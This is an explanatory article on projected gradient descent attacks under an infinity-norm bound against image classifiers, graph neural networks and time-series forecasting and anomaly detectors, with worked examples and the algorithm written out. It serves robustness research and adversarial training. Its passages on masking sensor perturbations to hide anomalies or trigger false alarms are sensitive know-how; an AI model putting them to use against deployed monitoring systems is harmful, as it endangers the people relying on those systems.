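# Projected gradient descent under an infinity-norm bound as an attack on images, graphs and time series

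## Adversarial examples, graph models and time-series models: the background

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general algorithm for optimising a function while staying inside an allowed region. In machine-learning security, the name usually means using it to search for a small change to a model's input that increases the model's error as much as possible. The most common definition of "small" limits how much any single number in the input may change, which is a bound on the infinity norm of the change (its largest absolute entry). Researchers use the method mainly to measure robustness, by counting how many of a model's correct answers stay correct under the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack on image classifiers, and others have since applied it to graphs and time series.

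### A model, its loss and two gradients

For the purposes of an attack, a trained model is a function that takes a vector $x$ of numbers, the features, and returns an output. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a vector of 784 features. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible class. The function also depends on its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the output is when the right answer is $y$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

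The gradient of the loss gives, for each variable, the rate at which the loss changes as that variable increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$, to change $\theta$ slightly so that the loss falls, while the data stay fixed. An attack holds $\theta$ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to change $x$ slightly so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has the model can get the attacker's gradient with little computation.

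For example, a model with two features and weights $w = (2, -1)$ gives the true class the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $x = (0.6, 0.2)$, the score $w \cdot x$ is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about $(-0.16, -0.05)$. The gradient with respect to the input is about $(-0.54, 0.27)$, so an attacker can increase the loss by lowering the first feature and raising the second. Changing each by 0.1 gives $x = (0.5, 0.3)$, a score of 0.7, a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40.

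That damage is small, but it grows with the number of features, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear model has $n$ features whose weights have average size $m$, and each feature moves by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With 784 features and weights of average size 1, the same step of 0.1 shifts the score by about 78. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they attacked a neural network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a single step of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

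### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image that a network gets wrong after a change too slight for a person to see. The current reference definition is broader. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model at deployment time. This definition does not require the change to be small, and "misbehavior" covers models that output numbers instead of classes. Researchers generally still require a small change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes an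 adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. For a classifier $f$ that is right about $x$, so that $f(x) = y$, the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ within a stated bound such that $f(x + \delta) \neq y$.

The perturbation has to be crafted, because random noise of the same size has very little effect. Szegedy and colleagues found changes to MNIST digits, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, that reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. When they added random noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the classifier was still right about half the time.

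NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks first by when they happen. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by planting altered examples in the training data. An evasion attack leaves training alone and alters the inputs of a model that is already trained. PGD is a method of evasion. (Mądry and colleagues also ran it during training, so that the model would learn from the altered images. That is a defence, called adversarial training, and not poisoning.)

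Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class, since any wrong answer counts as success, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried both on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many classes. They noted that untargeted attacks there can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also targeted the class the model considered least likely, which might make it classify a dog as an aeroplane. This distinction explains why descriptions of PGD differ. Vassilev and colleagues write that it minimises the loss, which fits a targeted attack, whereas the attack of Mądry and colleagues maximises it. Their attack is still called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same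 as descending on its negative.

How much the attacker knows matters a great deal, since PGD cannot run without a gradient. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- white-box: full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and its training data;
- black-box: minimal knowledge or none, often just the ability to submit inputs and look at the outputs;
- grey-box: anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

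White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers assume them because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should hold against the others. Computing $\nabla_x L$ requires the architecture and the parameters but not the training data. An attacker with exactly that knowledge is grey-box by NIST's definition, but many papers use "white-box" more loosely and would include this attacker. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses the term for access to any information about the classifier itself, including gradients.

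An attacker without access to the target's gradient usually trains a surrogate, a second model that imitates the target, then runs the attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target. How well this works depends on how well adversarial examples transfer between models, which varies. Szegedy and colleagues built examples that completely fooled one of six small MNIST classifiers and fed them to the other five, where the error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. A surrogate also helps when the target has no usable gradient. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked such a classifier, which labels a series by finding its closest match among stored examples after stretching or squeezing the time axis to line the two up. They trained a neural network to reproduce the classifier's answers and used the network's gradients for the attack.

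### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Two matrices describe it. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature, and the adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose four sensors sit along a pipe, each reporting pressure and temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, with an edge between each sensor and the next:

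$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A graph neural network (GNN) computes an output for each node from the features of that node and nearby nodes. Most GNNs use message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) brought several existing models together under this scheme. In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' vectors into a message and uses it to update its own vector, so after two layers information has travelled two edges.

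In the simplest version, each node's new vector is the average of its own and its neighbours'. Suppose someone lowers the pressure reading at sensor 1 by 0.6. After one round of averaging, the pressure value is 0.3 lower at sensor 1 than it would have been, 0.2 lower at sensor 2, and unchanged at sensors 3 and 4. After a second round, the drops are 0.25, 0.17, 0.07 and 0. The change at sensor 1 has now reached sensor 3, whose own reading was not altered, though in a much weaker form.

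Real GNNs put learned weights and a nonlinear function between the rounds. The model that most attack papers start from is Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). In its two-layer form it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after adding an edge from each node to itself and rescaling the entries by the number of edges at each node, so multiplying by it roughly averages over each node and its neighbours. $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are the learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into class probabilities. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) dropped the ReLU to get a simpler surrogate, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2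 X W)$, where $\hat{A}^2$ applies the two rounds of averaging.

The mixing makes these models useful. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of about 80% for a two-layer GCN, compared with about 56% for a two-layer network without the graph. The mixing also lets an attacker change the prediction for one node by altering another.

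GNNs have two common classification tasks. In graph classification, each input is a whole graph, such as a molecule, and the model labels it. In node classification, there is often a single large graph, such as a network of papers and citations, with known labels for a few nodes, and the model labels the rest. Evasion and poisoning are harder to separate in this second setting because the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training, so altering one before training also alters the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore retrained the model on the altered graph in their main attack, and treated evasion as a simpler variant in which the parameters learned from the clean graph stay fixed.

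### Time-series models

A time series is an ordered list of real values, $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$. The model's input is again a feature vector, with one feature per time step, or one per sensor at each time step if there are several sensors.

In classification, the model assigns a label to a whole series. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that tells coffee beans apart by their spectrographs. A small perturbation made it label Robusta beans as Arabica, which sell for more.

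A forecasting model takes recent readings and predicts the next one or the next several. The predictions are numbers, and the loss is usually the squared or absolute difference between the forecast and the actual value. Because there is no class label to change, an attack's success is measured by how much error it adds.

An anomaly detection model flags readings that do not fit the normal pattern, such as those from a failing pump. Many detectors forecast each reading and raise an alarm when the forecast error exceeds a threshold. An attacker may want to hide a real anomaly or set off a false alarm.

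A monitoring system produces readings continuously, but most models take an input of fixed length, so the usual solution is a sliding window. With a window of three readings, the model first receives $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, then $(x_2, x_3, x_4)$, then $(x_3, x_4, x_5)$, and so on. A series of $T$ readings therefore yields $T - 2$ inputs. Because $x_3$ appears in three of them, tampering with the sensor when it records $x_3$ changes all three inputs by the same amount, a complication that does not arise with separate images.

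### From images to graphs and time series

Adversarial examples predate deep learning's success. Vassilev and colleagues trace their use against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found them in deep image classifiers, using a computationally intensive optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this routine in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step that changes each feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues repeated this step many times at a smaller size, which became known as the basic iterative method (BIM), and showed that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. Mądry and colleagues started the repeated steps from random points in 2017 and named the attack PGD.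 The first attacks on graph neural networks came in 2018. Zügner and colleagues altered both edges and node features, and soon afterwards Dai and colleagues altered only edges. Attacks on time-series models followed in early 2019. Karim and colleagues trained one neural network to generate perturbations against another. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM on 85 datasets; the only earlier attempt they knew of had used a single simulated dataset. None of these first attacks on graphs and time series was PGD with a random start. The closest was BIM, which takes the same steps from the original input.

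## The infinity-norm bound and the problem the attack solves

FGSM, BIM and PGD use different steps, but they all look for a perturbation in the same region: the inputs that differ from the original by at most ε in every feature. The infinity norm expresses this limit as a single number. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $d$ entries, it is the largest absolute entry:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

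The perturbation $(0.3, -0.1, 0, 0.2)$, for example, has an infinity norm of 0.3. The ε-ball around an input $x$ contains every $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Each feature can independently take any value from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, so the ball is a box. With two features it is a square with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, with three it is a cube, and with $d$ features it has $2^d$ corners.

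If the input is a matrix, as with graphs or data from several sensors, the bound still applies to the largest absolute entry. In linear algebra, however, the "infinity norm" of a matrix usually means its largest row sum of absolute values. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, avoid the ambiguity by flattening the matrix into a vector. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, call the largest absolute entry the element-wise maximum norm.

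The original argument for this norm relied on the limited precision of image data. An 8-bit image stores each pixel in steps of 1/255 of the full range, which discards finer detail. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation if every entry is smaller than that step. This argument only justifies bounds below that step. Most experiments use larger ones, on the separate assumption that people still won't notice the change.

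### How other norms differ

Three other norms are common in research on adversarial examples. The 0-norm counts the features that change (it is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but the name has stuck). The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes, and the 2-norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders, as these changes to a 784-pixel image show:

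| Change | 0-norm | 1-norm | 2-norm | Infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

The second change is less than a third the size of the first in the infinity norm, but much larger by other common measures, such as Euclidean length. An infinity-norm bound lets all $d$ features change by the full ε, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which here is $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$.

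A Euclidean bound lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues tested one of their MNIST networks on perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 4.5, and noted that some of the resulting images could confuse a person. This limit is about half of 8.4, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.3, but it is enough to turn 20 pixels from fully black to fully white. A bound of 0.3 per pixel would not allow that.

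No norm is right for every problem. For example, a limit on the number of changed features suits an attacker who controls only a few sensors. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) treat the choice as specific to each domain and list alternatives that are not norms on pixel values, such as small rotations of an image.

### The min-max problem

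Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of allowed perturbations, in this case those with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues define the task of building a robust model as

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on one input. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimisation is robust training, which looks for parameters that minimise this average. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered data, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a robust model.

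In practice, robust training alternates between the two problems. For each batch, it runs an attack on every example and then updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss on the altered examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this update. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to $\theta$ equals the ordinary gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, because ReLU makes the loss non-smooth and an attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that these updates steadily reduced the adversarial loss.

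The inner problem also covers targeted attacks and forecasting models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, maximise the loss multiplied by $+1$ to push the forecast away from a reference series, or by $-1$ to pull it towards one. An attacker usually doesn't know the true future values, so the reference in untargeted attacks is the model's own forecast from the clean data.

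With cross-entropy loss, a model that misclassifies an input gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the inner maximum for an input is below 0.69, no attack within the ε-ball, including any not yet invented, can make the model misclassify it. The average $\rho$ gives a weaker guarantee. Because the loss is never negative, a $\rho$ of 0.07 means that the inner maximum can reach 0.69 for at most about 10% of inputs. The model would classify the rest correctly under any allowed attack.

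A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists by producing one, but a failed attack may have missed one. The loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so if PGD reaches 0.4, the true maximum could be 0.4 or 4. Robust accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations. One of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, for instance, had a robust accuracy of 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one random start, but 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts. Certification methods instead try to prove that no perturbation in a given region changes the model's answer, though they can fail to find a proof even when no such perturbation exists.

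### The linear case

A linear model is simple enough to solve the inner problem exactly. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, a perturbation changes it by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Within the box, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently, so the best strategy is to make every term as large as possible. This means setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which changes the score by

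$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Suppose the weights are $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and ε is 0.1. The perturbation $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ raises the score the most, by $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45$. The opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount.

With a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation then points in the same direction as the weights and is about $(0.094, -0.031, 0.016)$. It raises the score by $0.1 \times \sqrt{9 + 1 + 0.25}$, or about 0.32. A 1-norm bound of 0.1 allows an increase of only 0.3, which the attacker achieves by changing the first feature by 0.1 and leaving the others alone.

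The gap between the box and the Euclidean ball can grow with the number of features. If all 784 weights in the background section's example have size 1, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 allows a change of 2.8, while the box allows about 78. The same ε can therefore describe attacks of very different strength under different norms.

The formula also shows which inputs are safe. If the model with three weights assigns a class whenever the score is positive, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can change the class of an input that scores 0.4, but not of one that scores 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, also a linear classifier, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25.

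Robust training of such a model doesn't require a search for perturbations at all. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the inner maximum of the logistic loss is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b))\big),$$

and training can minimise this directly. A deep network has no comparably simple formula, because its gradient changes from one point in the box to another.

### What ε means depends on the scale of the data

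A value of ε can be interpreted only if the scale of the features is known. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, with pixels that run from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixels that run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 bound is 8/255, or about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the MNIST bound.

Preprocessing also changes the meaning of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which was the size of one step in an 8-bit image after the network converted the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004.

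Time-series papers use several other conventions. Consider a hypothetical temperature sensor with a recorded range of 0 to 40 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, which currently reads 20 °C. The pixel convention and three different meanings of "ε = 0.1" allow these changes:

| Convention | Largest change |
|---|---|
| 8/255 of the range, as for pixels | 1.3 °C |
| 0.1 after scaling the range to [0, 1] | 4 °C |
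| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.5 °C |
| 10% of the current reading | 2 °C |

Xaviar and Ardakanian scale their sensor data to [0, 1] and set ε to 0.1, so the attack can change each reading by up to a tenth of its sensor's range. This convention is sensitive to outliers because the range depends only on the two most extreme readings. If a sensor normally reads between 20 and 25 °C but once recorded 120 °C because of a fault, its range is 100 °C and the bound is 10 °C, twice the normal variation.

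A bound set as a multiple of the standard deviation is less sensitive to a single bad reading. Zhang and colleagues use a similar bound, but they multiply ε by the variance of the input, the square of the standard deviation, so the bound depends on the choice of units. For a series with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a factor of 0.5 allows a change of 2 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same series has a standard deviation of 3.6 °F, and the formula allows a change of 6.48 °F, or 3.6 °C. Using the standard deviation itself would allow a change of 1 °C in both cases.

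*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) requires $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon|x_i|$, with ε = 0.1, so each reading can change by at most 10%. The allowed region is still a box, but its width is different for each reading, and a reading of zero cannot change at all. That might be reasonable for a count of cars on an empty road, but it makes little sense for temperature, where zero depends on the scale. At the freezing point of water, a 10% bound allows no change if the temperature is recorded in Celsius, a change of about 1.8 °C if it is recorded in Fahrenheit, and about 27 °C if it is recorded in kelvin.

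A bound can also be too large for any classifier to withstand. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and ε is at least 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square by setting all its pixels to 0.5. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues raised this point about a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The paper had tested its model only with FGSM, which evidently did not find the worst perturbation.

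The same problem can arise at smaller bounds. If two inputs from different classes differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every feature, their boxes overlap, so no classifier can give every point in each box the class of that box's original input.

### Narrowing the allowed set

The plain ε-ball often includes inputs that the attacker could not produce. The simplest correction is to restrict each feature to its valid range. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the allowed interval for pixel $x_i$ runs from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$. A black pixel can then become lighter but not darker. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the restriction removes about half of the interval for most of them.

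Each feature can instead have its own bound $\varepsilon_i$. In the linear case, the largest change in the score is then $\sum_i \varepsilon_i|w_i|$. If the first feature in the earlier example cannot change and the other two keep a bound of 0.1, the largest change falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, argue that a uniform bound suits images better than data on malware, credit applications or spam accounts. A credit application might include age, income and number of dependants, which have different scales and are correlated. They replace the usual limit with $\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $\Omega$ is a matrix. With the infinity norm and a diagonal $\Omega$, feature $i$ gets the bound $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. A full matrix can also account for correlations, so that a change that fits the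 usual relationship between two features uses less of the budget than one that breaks it.

One of Erdemir and colleagues' methods for choosing these bounds gives wider bounds to features that correlate more strongly with the label. This directs the perturbation towards features that matter for the prediction, but does not by itself make the altered data more realistic. For Windows malware, they also tried bounds based on expert knowledge, which allowed changes only to the groups of features that known attacks affect when they add bytes to a file.

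Per-feature bounds also help describe a model's robustness. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares the largest equal-sided box that its method can certify to a box whose sides may differ. For one MNIST image and a robustly trained model, the uniform bound was 0.057, while the non-uniform bounds had a geometric mean of 0.146. For a normally trained model, the figures were 0.040 and 0.045. The robust model evidently tolerated much larger changes in some pixels than in others, which a single value of ε would not show.

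Where the attacker controls only some of the nodes or sensors, a mask limits which rows of the feature matrix can change. Take the four pipe sensors from the background section, and suppose that the attacker controls only sensor 1. The altered input is

$$X' = X + M \odot \Delta, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Delta$ is the perturbation matrix and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With ε = 0.1, sensor 1's pressure can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0 and its temperature from 0.1 to 0.3, while the other three sensors keep their original readings.

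The mask must multiply the perturbation, not the data. Xaviar and Ardakanian's update rule, as printed, multiplies the whole feature matrix by the mask, which would set every unselected sensor's row to zero. That contradicts their conditions that at most $B$ rows may change, no entry may change by more than ε, and the target sensor's row must stay the same. Liu and colleagues impose equivalent conditions on forecasting. The attacker can alter a limited number of series, but not the one whose forecast is under attack. Zhang and colleagues limit the share of time steps that can change, since they consider a single norm insufficient for time series. With their usual window of 128 readings and a share of 25%, the attacker can alter 32 readings, by default the most recent ones.

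The allowed set is still a box under a fixed mask, but not under a budget, because the attacker can also choose which rows to change. One of Xaviar and Ardakanian's datasets, from a water-treatment testbed, has 51 nodes. With one node as the target and a budget of five, the attacker can choose from 2,118,760 sets of nodes, each with its own box. Both papers avoid searching every combination. Xaviar and Ardakanian choose the nodes first and then run PGD on them. One of Liu and colleagues' methods runs PGD on every series and then keeps only the permitted series with the largest total changes.

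## How projected gradient descent finds a perturbation

PGD treats a deep network as linear near the current input and takes the best small step under that approximation. It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

### The sign step

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss at the current input. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta.$$

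The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to maximise $g \cdot \delta$. This is the linear problem from the previous section, with the gradient in place of the weights. If no feature may move by more than $\alpha$, the best step is

$$\delta_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i),$$

which raises the approximate loss by $\alpha\|g\|_1$. The sign is $+1$ for a positive number, $-1$ for a negative one and 0 for zero.

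The two-feature model in the background section had a gradient of $(-0.54, 0.27)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sign step is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the predicted increase in the loss is $0.1 \times (0.54 + 0.27)$, or about 0.08. The loss rose by 0.09, from 0.31 to 0.40.

FGSM takes this step once, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the ε-ball. A weaker condition is enough: if no entry of the gradient changes sign within the ball, the loss only rises as each feature moves in its FGSM direction, so the maximum is at the corner FGSM chooses. Logistic regression meets this condition, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues could describe FGSM as exact for that model, but deep networks generally do not meet it.

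As in the linear case, the attack steps along the sign of the gradient because the infinity norm limits each step. Haldar and Song (2023) note in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that a Euclidean limit would give steps along the gradient itself.

### Projection is clipping

A few sign steps can carry a feature outside the ε-ball. Projection then replaces the point with the nearest allowed one. The squared Euclidean distance between a point $v$ and a candidate $z$ is $\sum_i (v_i - z_i)^2$. In a box, each $z_i$ can take any value in its interval regardless of the others, so the nearest point minimises each term separately. If $v_i$ is inside its interval it stays where it is, and otherwise it moves to the closer end:

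$$\Pi(v)_i = \min\big(x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max(x_i - \varepsilon,\ v_i)\big).$$

The valid range of the features is also a box, and the intersection of two overlapping boxes is a box. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, note that clipping to both limits is therefore still a projection. For a pixel of 0.05 with ε = 0.1, the allowed interval is 0 to 0.15, so clipping changes 0.18 to 0.15 and $-0.02$ to 0. The two clips can be applied in either order as long as the original input is valid.

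Projection onto a Euclidean ball shrinks all the entries of the perturbation by the same factor, whereas clipping to a box changes each entry independently.

Clipping can shorten or cancel a feature's move but cannot reverse it. A clipped sign step therefore never lowers the linear approximation of the loss, and it can lower the true loss only if the gradient changes enough during the step. This seems to be uncommon in practice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports on an attack with the same kind of projection, aimed at models that keep adapting after deployment. Between 3.2% and 3.4% of its projected updates failed to improve the attack's objective. Rejecting those updates reduced the attack's success rate by at most 0.38 percentage points.

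### The algorithm

PGD needs a bound ε, a step size α, a number of steps $K$ and a number of random starts $R$. For each input $x$ with true label $y$, it runs as follows:

1. Draw each entry of $\delta$ at random, uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip $x + \delta$ to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Add α to every feature with a positive gradient and subtract α from every feature with a negative one.
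4. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Clip every feature of $x + \delta$ to its valid range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run $K$ times.
7. Return to step 1 until there have been $R$ starts, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

If $\Pi$ stands for both clips, steps 2 to 5 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

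Mądry and colleagues printed the formula with $x$ instead of $x^t$ inside the gradient. An attack that followed it literally would move in the same direction at every step and lose its advantage over FGSM.

Durgule (2026) describes a typical recent set-up in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. The attack on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, uses a uniform random start, 20 steps of 0.25ε and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image. Choosing the worst result per image is stricter than choosing the worst run. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, but the first run fools it on images 1 and 2, and the second fools it on images 2 and 3. Robust accuracy is 50% under either run alone, but only image 4 survives both, so the correct figure is 25%.

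### Why "descent" climbs, and how to aim at a class

The update adds the gradient of the loss because the attack descends on the negative of the loss. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that PGD is the standard name even though the steps increase the loss.

A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen class $y'$, so it subtracts the gradient instead:

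$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y'))\big).$$

Kurakin and colleagues used this update to push images towards the least likely class. Another option is to keep the plus sign and change the objective. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses a single ascent rule for both kinds of attack. Its targeted version maximises the negative of a distance to the target, which is the same as minimising that distance.

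Targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal when a classifier has only two classes. When it has more, either attack can succeed where the other fails. With 40 steps from one start, a targeted attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network to 92.7%, and an untargeted attack reduced it to 93.2%.

### An example with two features

The following loss is simple enough to work through by hand, but curved enough to defeat FGSM:

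$$L(\delta_1, \delta_2) = \delta_1 - 0.5\,\delta_2 + 20\,\delta_1\delta_2, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

Its gradient is $(1 + 20\delta_2,\ -0.5 + 20\delta_1)$, which at the origin is $(1, -0.5)$. FGSM therefore raises the first feature and lowers the second, which moves the input to $(0.1, -0.1)$. The linear approximation gives a loss of 0.15 there, but the product term adds $-0.2$, so the actual loss is $-0.05$, below the starting loss of 0. Along the line from the origin to that corner, the loss rises to about 0.028 when each feature has moved by 0.0375, and then falls.

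Steps of 0.04 from the origin start in the same direction but soon turn:

| Step | Point $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, −0.5) |
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.028 | (0.2, 0.3) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 | (1, 1.1) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.04) | 0.16 | (1.8, 1.5) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.08) | 0.22 | (2.6, 1.5) |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 | (3, 1.5) |

After the first step, the gradient for the second feature has changed sign, so that feature starts moving in the opposite direction. Clipping stops the first feature at 0.1 in the third step and the second feature at 0.1 in the fifth. Both gradients are positive at this corner, so further steps change nothing. This corner has the highest loss in the box.

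A start near $(-0.1, -0.1)$ instead ends at that corner, with a loss of 0.15. The gradient there is $(-1, -2.5)$, so both features stay at their lower limits. Small steps cannot lead from there to the corner with a loss of 0.25, so the attack can find that corner only from a new start.

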